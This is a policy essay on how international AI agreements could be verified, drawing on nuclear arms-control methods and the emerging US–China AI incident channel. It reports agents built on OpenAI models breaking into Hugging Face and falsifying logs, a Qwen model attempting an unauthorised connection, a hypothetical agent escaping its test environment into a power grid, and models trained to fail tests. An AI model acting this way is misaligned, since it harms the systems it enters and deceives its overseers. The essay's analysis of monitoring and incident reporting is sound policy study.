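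Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But their estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government is, they think even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

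### Promising not to block the view

Satellites and other national technical means are most useful if the other side does not obstruct them. Several US–Soviet treaties therefore barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means, for example by blinding a satellite, and from hiding things in ways that would defeat such monitoring.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found 10 clauses of the first kind and 7 of the second, all in bilateral treaties. They say a multilateral AI treaty that left national technical means unobstructed would be novel, but the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, contains both kinds of clause. Such clauses are still rare outside US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements, perhaps because few countries have spy satellites and the rest gain little by protecting them.

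An AI version would need to say what counts as interference. Blinding a satellite clearly would count. It is less clear whether a company would be interfering if it put its cooling equipment underground, built its own power station or stopped publishing its electricity use, since it might have ordinary commercial reasons for each. Negotiators could list the features that large data centres must leave visible, such as cooling towers and power lines, but the list would not help with sites too small to have them.

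The clauses are also useful when inspections stop. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia and the United States said they would keep to New START's limits after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. Without inspections, each had to rely much more on its own intelligence. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads a missile carries, just as they can't show what a data centre is training.

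### The inspections nobody asks for

Clues from outside are only useful if someone can follow them up. The Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have the ideal tool for this, the challenge inspection, which any member can request if it suspects another. Wasil and colleagues explain that inspectors can start within 12 hours of notification and that the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive only if three-quarters of its 41 members agree.

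No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018, a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined what a request would involve and called it "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent.

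Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. This explanation fits Syria, which Russia protected, better than it fits Iran. Voting power can't be the reason, because Russia couldn't have blocked a request on its own.

The risks to the accuser probably matter more. It may have to reveal what its spies know to tell inspectors where to look. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has been moved, the accused state can claim that they cleared it. The accused state can also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. In Syria, members had less risky options, since the OPCW could send fact-finding missions and the UN helped set up special investigations, which established that chemical weapons had been used.

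An unused right might still deter some cheating, but there is no way to measure how much. Governments have little reason to fear the right, because nobody has used it in almost thirty years.

### Would automatic triggers help?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a system in which inspections can start without anyone making an accusation. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any records that companies volunteer. An unexplained anomaly in computing activity would automatically start an inspection. Governments could still request inspections, and the largest sites would get routine visits.

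This would solve a real problem, because a diplomat wouldn't have to accuse anyone, and a visit would be less insulting if the same rule had sent inspectors to several other countries that year. But there are serious objections.

False alarms are one problem. If the network covered 20,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each year, inspectors would make 200 visits a year to innocent sites. Some of those would be military or intelligence sites, and a government might leave the treaty rather than open them to inspectors. The number of visits itself looks manageable, since the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year.

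Governments would also argue over what should trigger an inspection. Publishing the rules would let a cheating member stay just below the threshold, but keeping them secret would require members to trust whoever set them. A rival might create a false anomaly, perhaps by tampering with grid data, to get inspectors into a building it wanted to know more about.

The data would come largely from the countries and companies under suspicion. A hidden site with its own generators and no cloud customers would produce little that the network could detect. Challenge inspections are meant for this kind of site.

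Finally, an automatic trigger can require an inspection but can't make a government admit the inspectors, as the dispute over Iraq's palaces showed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation, which would at least prevent a government from gaining by stalling. Someone would still have to decide on the punishment, and having powerful allies would again help a government at that point.

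Josephine Schwab, who studied treaty triggers at the same Uppsala event, describes AI as "lacking adequate physical inspectability". That is a fair description of models but too pessimistic about the chips they run on, which inspectors can count and test. Automatic triggers would therefore work best for rules about large-scale computing.

### No AI inspections yet

As of the start of December 2026, there is no public record of any international AI inspection, and no treaty gives inspectors the right to carry one out. The closest existing practice is the checks that American officials make on exported chips under US law. Even these are limited, because the agency responsible, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is short of money and works with outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

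The Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration from November 2026, is a small step towards outside checks. France led it, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States and China have not signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* notes that the declaration isn't binding.

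If governments agreed to pause AI training tomorrow, they would have to use fairly crude methods. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same fallback, with states powering off or disconnecting their chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown is much easier to check than a limit on training, since a chip with no power can't train anything. But it would stop data centres from running the models that companies and governments already use, so states would give up a lot by agreeing to it.

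## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

States would give up less if inspectors could check what data centres were running without shutting them down. But inspectors could also learn how a rival's models work. Physicists have spent decades on the similar problem of confirming that a nuclear warhead is real without learning its design. Inspectors need to check because a government could hand over fakes for destruction and keep the real weapons.

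In the 1960s, American officials studied how to check compliance without exposing secrets, in a programme called Cloudgap. They considered looking at the weapons, measuring their radiation and analysing their material. Doing any of these securely was "a difficult and possibly insurmountable problem", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. Later treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead.

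### Managed access and information barriers

The simplest protection is managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors check one fact at a site while other things stay hidden. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows a host facing a challenge inspection to remove papers from offices, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. Under New START, hosts could cover a missile's warheads before inspectors counted them. A data centre could do something similar by blanking its screens while inspectors read serial numbers.

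Covers don't help when inspectors need to know what an object contains. A radiation detector can show that there is plutonium inside, but the same reading can also reveal how much there is and how it is arranged.

An information barrier is a device that takes the full reading, analyses it internally and shows only a green or red light. It can check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, which is a set of readings from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an attribute system between 1996 and 2002. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the agreed ranges for attributes are hard to set, because narrow ranges reveal too much about the design and wide ones make it easier to pass off a fake. A template is harder to fool, but the device has to store secret readings from the warhead.

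Neither side has much reason to trust a device that the other built. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain that the host worries about a hidden channel that leaks the reading, while the inspector worries about a hidden switch that falsely turns the light green. Inspectors might want to take the device apart afterwards to look for such a switch, but by then its memory may contain secrets. After almost thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both sides.

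To reduce this suspicion, Kütt and Glaser cleverly used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit. Nobody designing the processor in the 1970s had any reason to sabotage it for a future warhead inspection. With a detector attached, the computer could pick up subtle differences in radiation in two to three minutes. However, the test used ordinary laboratory sources in a mock warhead, and the detector needed newly built circuit cards, which both sides would have to check.

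### A detector with nothing secret to hide

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented the idea in the 1980s. Alexander Glaser, who works on nuclear security at Princeton University, heard about it from a computer scientist at a faculty lunch, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science*.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) uses marbles to explain how compliance could be checked without exposing secrets. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket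 of the last pair. If the totals match, so did the bags, and Bob still doesn't know how many marbles were in them.

The full proposal, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead, and an array of detectors behind it counts those that get through. The counts form a picture of the warhead's secret interior, so before the inspection, the host privately loads each detector with the "negative" of that picture.

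Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish at 1,000 counts. At one position, a genuine warhead adds 300, so the host preloads 700. The inspector sees 1,000, the same as if there had been nothing in the beam. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 450:

| Item in the beam | Preload | Added by the beam | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with the correct preload | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
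| Fake, with the correct preload | 700 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Fake, with a preload made for the fake | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Genuine, with a preload made for the fake | 550 | 300 | 850 |

Counts like these vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected total. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so a reading of 1,150 is nearly five standard deviations too high. A genuine warhead would give a reading that far off only a few times in a million.

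The third row of the table shows how the host could cheat. To prevent this, the inspector has the host prepare one set of detectors for the suspect item and another for a reference warhead known to be real, then randomly chooses which set to use on each. If the host is cheating, there is a 50 percent chance that each set is used on the item it was prepared for. Otherwise the readings are 1,150 and 850, and the host is caught. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

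The random variation in the readings must not reveal secrets either. If the host loaded exactly 700 counts every time, only the warhead's 300 counts would vary, and the readings would vary by about 17 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough readings could work out the 300 from that. The host therefore has to load the detectors with a neutron source, so that the preload varies randomly too.

This depends on the reference warhead being real, because a fake would match other fakes. The usual plan is for inspectors to arrive at a missile base unannounced and pick a weapon at random. Both sides then guard it on the way to the test site.

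### The experiments so far

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the protocol on aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes had no electronics that anyone could tamper with.

The researchers set the expected total at 1,191 bubbles and compared five objects with the reference. The identical one passed. The test overwhelmingly rejected three fakes, which had the pattern swapped from left to right, a steel cube added, or a steel cube removed. The result was less clear for the fourth fake, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would want to repeat the measurement.

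The readings were also noisier than in the ideal case, partly because of detector calibration errors. With that noise, the fake in the table would be about three standard deviations off instead of nearly five. Philippe and colleagues say that more calibration would reduce the noise.

With ten items and a 10 percent chance of missing a mismatch, they calculate that a cheating host could still escape detection 19 percent of the time in one round. They think the risk of being caught may be enough to deter cheating, especially as a failed attempt could reveal some of the host's secrets.

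Fast neutrons interact with different isotopes in similar ways, so this method could miss a fake with the right shape but the wrong grade of plutonium. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. The host places a filter of secret composition in the beam, and inspectors compare the filtered readings from the reference and the test item.

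The researchers used molybdenum and tungsten to stand in for plutonium isotopes. In about five minutes per object, their system rejected two fakes with the wrong mixture of metals. A third fake, a box instead of a cylinder, looked identical to the genuine object from the front, but not after the researchers turned both objects. In practice, technicians would first have to take a warhead apart, because slow neutrons barely penetrate its explosive.

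Other teams are trying to make the equipment simpler. Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, has a system called CONFIDANTE that compares two objects on opposite sides of a detector. The count stays steady if they match, and the host doesn't have to preload anything. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues showed in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025) that CONFIDANTE could accept a match and reject a mismatch. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method that uses a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness as the filter, which is meant to spare inspectors from authenticating digital hardware.

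*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (2025), by Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, describes a neural network trained on simulated warheads so that inspectors wouldn't need a reference weapon. This would avoid storing a secret template, and one system could check several designs. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the system can tell real warheads from decoys, but simulations are weaker evidence than measurements. Each side would also have to make sure that the other hadn't trained the network to accept particular fakes.

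No treaty has used any of these systems. Mayhew and colleagues call zero-knowledge methods promising, but warn that they are complicated and that most government negotiators don't know them well.

### Rerunning part of the computation

For AI, the equivalent question is whether a developer trained a model in the way it claims. Inspectors could check this using a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. One side hands over a code that fixes the contents of a secret record, and can't change the record later without being found out. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that uses commitments to track warheads. A check on AI training would go like this:

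1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It gives inspectors a hash of each checkpoint and of the code and data it used. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
2. After training, the inspectors choose some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those intervals onto a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and can guard.
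4. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. It tells the inspectors only whether they match.

If there are 1,000 equal intervals and the inspectors choose 30, the check takes 3 percent of the computing used for the original training. If the developer falsified 100 intervals, the inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of catching it. If it falsified only ten, the chance is 26 percent.

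As in the warhead protocol, the host has to commit before the inspectors make a random choice. But the trusted cluster is closer to an information barrier, because it holds the secret files and both sides have to trust its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". Cryptographers can produce true zero-knowledge proofs of a computation, but producing one takes far more computing than the computation itself, so it isn't practical for a large training run.

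Even if a developer is honest, a rerun of its declared work may not match exactly, because chips sometimes add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a developer might be able to hide a change within them. A successful rerun also shows only that the declared work took place, so the developer could still have trained something else on other chips at the same site.

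### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, combines these checks with several others in six layers. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The layers are meant to work largely independently, so that if a violator gets past one, another may still catch them.

**Security features inside the chip.** The chip keeps a record of what it has run, and inspectors analyse the record without seeing the secrets in it. This could expose a false declaration more accurately than the other methods. Companies already defend against ordinary hackers with some of these features, such as secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unauthorised software, and Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip is using it. There is not yet a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design,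 or to identify its work even if the owner has disguised it. Chipmakers would also have to adopt the new designs, and owners might have to replace older chips.

A **network tap** is a device outside the chips that copies the data passing between them and checks it for anything that doesn't fit the declared work. Engineers could add taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. Engineers still have to design the taps or find suitable ones, build trusted clusters, and work out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

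A related device is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can check the chip's memory against the declared work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart expected most other methods to need years of research too.

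They also suggest a simpler restriction that needs no access to code. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but limit their connection to the outside. The chips could still serve users, since a written answer is only a few kilobytes. But joining a larger training run would require exchanging model updates with other chips, and one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers are getting better at training with less communication, though, which weakens this method.

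**Analogue sensors**, such as power meters, estimate how much computing a site has done. Inspectors compare the total with the declared work and rerun samples of that work to check the declaration. This could reveal an undeclared training run in a known data centre. Researchers still need to work out how much power each kind of work should use and how to spot code and data designed to fool a rerun. They also need suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. In the chip register example, a large training run took less than 1 percent of the company's yearly chip time, so a 2 percent error in the power estimate could hide such a run if it were spread over the whole year.

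**Whistleblower programmes.** Staff could report violations of any kind, including hidden data centres, through a confidential channel. Governments could set this up without new technology, but whistleblowers would need protection from their own state.

Inspectors interview engineers and managers separately and look for inconsistencies. How well this works depends on how well the people interviewed can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

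**National intelligence.** Spies, intercepted communications and hacking could reveal any of these violations and don't require the other side's permission. But other countries can't easily check the evidence.

The layers are probably less independent than they look. Taps and sensors may both depend on the same trusted clusters, and a state that keeps its engineers loyal or frightened weakens all three methods that rely on people. If six independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. If the layers instead failed together within three independent groups (chips, outside devices and people), the figure would be 12.5 percent.

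Baker and his co-authors accept that a violator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner, so an early agreement would have to depend heavily on them.

### Cankaya's two computers

Naci Cankaya's draft proposal tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own computers, and the two sets communicate only by light. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, which gives each side an identical copy.

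The inspectors' computer inside the building monitors everything that leaves, but it may send out only a number for each piece of data, its hash and a signature. These messages go through the operator, which can calculate the same hash to make sure that no secrets are hidden in it. The inspectors then ask to audit particular outputs. In a sealed room, the operator supplies the model and the user's original request, and both sides' computers repeat the calculation. The inspectors' computer can also check whether the answer broke the treaty's rules, but only the result leaves the room.

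Like random checks on chips, these audits would catch large-scale cheating but could miss rare misuse. Even after 300 audits without a violation, about 1 percent of the traffic could still break the rules, or 100,000 answers a day out of ten million.

The design is mainly for auditing finished models as they run. Training is harder to audit because the chips constantly exchange data and there can be long gaps between checkpoints. A secret training run might also send nothing out of the building until it was finished, so inspectors would still need power readings or another way to account for the chips. Many parts of the proposal need more work, but using two untrusted computers is a good response to the problem that delayed information barriers for thirty years, as long as both sides can keep the sealed room secure.

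### Where the ideas came from

Arms control specialists worked out what a device has to do before both sides can trust it. They also developed managed access, information barriers and the procedures for choosing and guarding a reference warhead. Interviews and national intelligence are also long-standing arms control methods.

Zero-knowledge proofs, hashes and commitments came from cryptography. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, and Robert Goldston, a plasma physicist, collaborated on the warhead protocol. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) then worked out more general definitions for proofs about physical objects. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the idea with a team of instrument builders, cryptographers and arms control verification staff.

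The technical parts of the AI proposals come more from computer security. Engineers developed secure boot and Confidential Computing to protect ordinary customers, and the method of rerunning training came from machine learning research. The 2014 warhead paper suggested that its ideas could protect confidential data outside disarmament. But a neutron detector can't check a training run, so mainly the way of thinking about two parties who don't trust each other carried over.

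### What a training record can't show

A complete and truthful training record would prove that a developer had stayed under a computing limit, but it would not show whether the model could help someone plan a cyberattack. Baker and his co-authors say governments need a separate analysis of whether a technical rule, such as a maximum number of operations or a maximum test score, addresses the danger they are worried about.

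Warhead inspectors can compare an object with a real warhead, but there is no reference model that all dangerous AI models resemble. Two models with completely different files might be equally good at finding software flaws. AI inspectors therefore have to test what each model can do.

Confidential Computing could help inspectors test a model without seeing the model itself or revealing the test questions to the developer. Hashes could also confirm that the tested model is the one later released, so the developer couldn't submit a harmless substitute. But current chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so many important properties could remain impossible to verify even with perfect security.

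A low score might mean that the model is safe, that the test missed something, or that the developer trained the model to fail. A verified training record could help with the last of these, because inspectors could search the training data for examples that teach the model to give wrong answers. They would have to run the search inside the trusted cluster and know what such examples look like.

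## Confidence-building measures and incident channels

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise. These measures can lower the risk of accidental war by making each side less likely to mistake an accident or a drill for an attack. They require neither inspections nor changes to either side's weapons.

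In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Most of the precedents for such measures come from the Cold War.

### Three Cold War tools

| Tool | What triggers a message | Who sends it | What the other side does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A crisis that one leader thinks the other might misread | The leader, through operators on permanent duty | Operators translate it and take it to their own leader, who decides how to respond |
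| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | A dangerous exercise, a manoeuvre near the other side's ship, or a collision | Naval commands, ships' captains and naval attachés | Ships keep clear, and the two navies review incidents once a year |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | An event on an agreed list, such as a missile test | Duty officers, using a standard format | Duty officers translate it and forward it to the people who need to know |

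The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which urgent messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. It carried text instead of speech, which gave translators time to work. During the 1967 Middle East war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt.

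The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with US and Soviet captains who harassed each other's ships. It banned mock attacks and gave crews signals for announcing what they were about to do, but it did not limit the size of either fleet. The two navies kept holding their annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other military contacts stopped.

The risk reduction centres handle routine notices. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test and says where the missile will be launched and where it will come down. The political scientist Erica Lonergan writes in War on the Rocks (2026) that the American centre was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises.

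A notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In 1995 Norway, which was not part of this system, told Russia it was about to launch a research rocket. The notice never got to the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alert reached President Yeltsin.

### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi decided in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The first session took place in September during trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in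 New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House described much the same thing as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while the Chinese text says "AI", so the two sides have not yet agreed on a term for the technology whose incidents they are supposed to report.

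Bessent raised expectations before the next summit by saying in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November lasted about an hour and produced a spoken understanding about military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much narrower. It could allow an autonomous drone to choose a target as long as a person had ordered the operation. Diplomats in Geneva spent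 three years on this kind of question.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That phrase could cover a weapon, a chatbot or the whole technology. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), but he is not reported to have listed any.

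The Chinese account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Published accounts don't describe an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

#### The statement of 2024

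The Shenzhen understanding extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year earlier, the State Department had dropped similar wording from its declaration on military AI.

The statement covers the final decision but not the information behind it. A president could make the decision personally and still rely on an AI warning system that had wrongly reported a launch. Lonergan is also concerned about this. She cites a false AI-written intelligence report that nearly caused a US–China war in spring 2026, and research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

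No official talks on the subject followed the 2024 statement, according to the Bulgarian article *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, which retells a New York Times report. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have not formally committed to keeping AI out of the launch decision, though they find it easy to reject the idea of involving AI in it.

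### Four things nobody has defined

**The threshold.** The two governments haven't said what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the talks to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The choice would matter in practice:

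| Incident | Report any unauthorised access | Report only serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to connect to a foreign server and fails | No | No |
| An agent reads files in a government health portal | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent shuts down a hospital's computers | Yes | Yes |
| An agent enters a nuclear command network and changes nothing | Yes | No |

The last row shows a serious weakness in a threshold based on harm, which would not cover the intrusion most likely to start a war. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident involving nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A threshold based on access would cover it, but could produce so many minor reports that officials stopped reading them carefully. Negotiators could combine the two, with a low threshold for a short list of critical systems and a higher one for everything else.

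**Reporting by companies.** A government can announce its own missile tests, but it may not know what an AI company's agents are doing, so Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic rules that make major companies report serious incidents. Companies have reasons to delay reporting, including lawsuits and bad publicity, and sometimes they don't know that their own agents caused an incident. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

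Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators, who can read server logs at any hour and know whom to alert. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department. But an analysis published by Fudan University in May noted that trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI for both countries.

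The fourth gap is **protection of sensitive data**. A useful report should include details such as the addresses the agent used, the passwords it obtained and the software flaw it exploited, but the same flaw may still be unpatched in the sender's own networks. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how both sides protect such information.

### An agent in the wrong network

Suppose that an American company is testing an agent on a difficult task. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds a route onto the internet and enters the control network of a Chinese power company. With a working channel, the response might go like this:

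1. The power company's staff notice the intrusion and trace it to rented servers in the United States. They can't tell whether they are looking at a malfunction, a criminal or an American military operation.
2. The AI company finds out what its agent has done, stops it and tells the US government.
3. An American duty officer checks the incident against the threshold and sends a first message. It gives the time, the affected network and the agent's addresses, and says that the activity was unauthorised and is under investigation.
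4. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message and compares it with the power company's logs. If the details match, the officer tells the people in charge of cyber defence, who can hold off on retaliating.
5. The two sides exchange updates until the agent is out of the network and both know what it changed.

At present the process could fail at the second step. If the company takes a week to recognise its own agent, as OpenAI did, the US government has nothing to report while the Chinese government decides how to respond. The American duty officer might have to answer a question from China before knowing the facts, so the channel should carry questions as well as notices.

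It also isn't always obvious which country should send the message. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) mentions a case from Cohere, an AI company in Toronto, in which a Qwen model tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during testing. The model's developer was also in China, but a Canadian company was running the test. Anyone can download many of the Qwen models, and their developer can't know what most copies do.

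#### Why should Beijing believe it?

Radar crews can check a notice of a missile launch by seeing whether the launch happens at the stated time and place. A claim that an intrusion was an accident is much harder to check, since a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to send the same message.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials initially see a 20 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect Washington to report 90 percent of accidents promptly, but also to claim an accident after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. The chance of receiving a message is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84 percent. Once a message arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is 0.12 / 0.84, so the officials' estimate falls only from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

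If no message comes, the estimated probability of an attack rises to 50 percent, because accidents and attacks each account for 8 of the remaining 16 points. Silence can therefore be more alarming when a channel usually works than when no channel exists.

Details would make the message more convincing. The United States could say that the agent would stop at a particular minute, or name files it had altered that China had not yet found. An attacker could do this too, but only by giving up the operation.

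### Lonergan's case, and the objections

Lonergan argues that people should judge the channel as a confidence-building measure. It doesn't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, so it would fail any test meant for an arms control treaty. She thinks such a treaty is unlikely. New START has expired, there are now three major nuclear powers, and governments that don't know how useful military AI will become are reluctant to limit it. Both countries still want to avoid a war neither intended, and the same interest was enough for Washington and Moscow to build the hotline.

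This standard seems right but fairly easy to meet, because almost any conversation between rivals looks better than none. Lonergan herself warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

Nobody can enforce voluntary measures, and Lonergan accepts that they are easy to abandon. He gives the example of Russia, which announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. But enforcement matters less here than in a treaty that limits weapons, because a government whose AI agent has caused an accident usually wants the other side to know it was an accident. That incentive disappears when the accident is embarrassing or the agent has obtained something valuable.

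Lonergan argues that a departure from expected behaviour may also give early warning of trouble. That requires clear expectations, which a spoken agreement on human involvement in "major" operations doesn't provide.

Either side could also use the channel to gather intelligence. A government that reports an intrusion shows what it can detect, and one that asks for technical details may be looking for weak points. A government could even report made-up incidents to see how the other side investigates. This is a version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also help an enemy. The risk is much smaller than with inspections because the sender chooses what to disclose, but the more the sender leaves out, the less reason the other side has to believe the message.

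The objection to incident channels with the best evidence is that they may go unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the usefulness of the existing military line. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

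A cyber exchange between automated systems could escalate in minutes. The US and Chinese governments could authorise duty officers in advance to send a standard reply saying only that they had received the message and were investigating. The reply wouldn't settle anything, but it would show the other side that someone was there. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue for regular contact in their commentary, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). The annual meetings between the two countries' navies are a good precedent for such contact.

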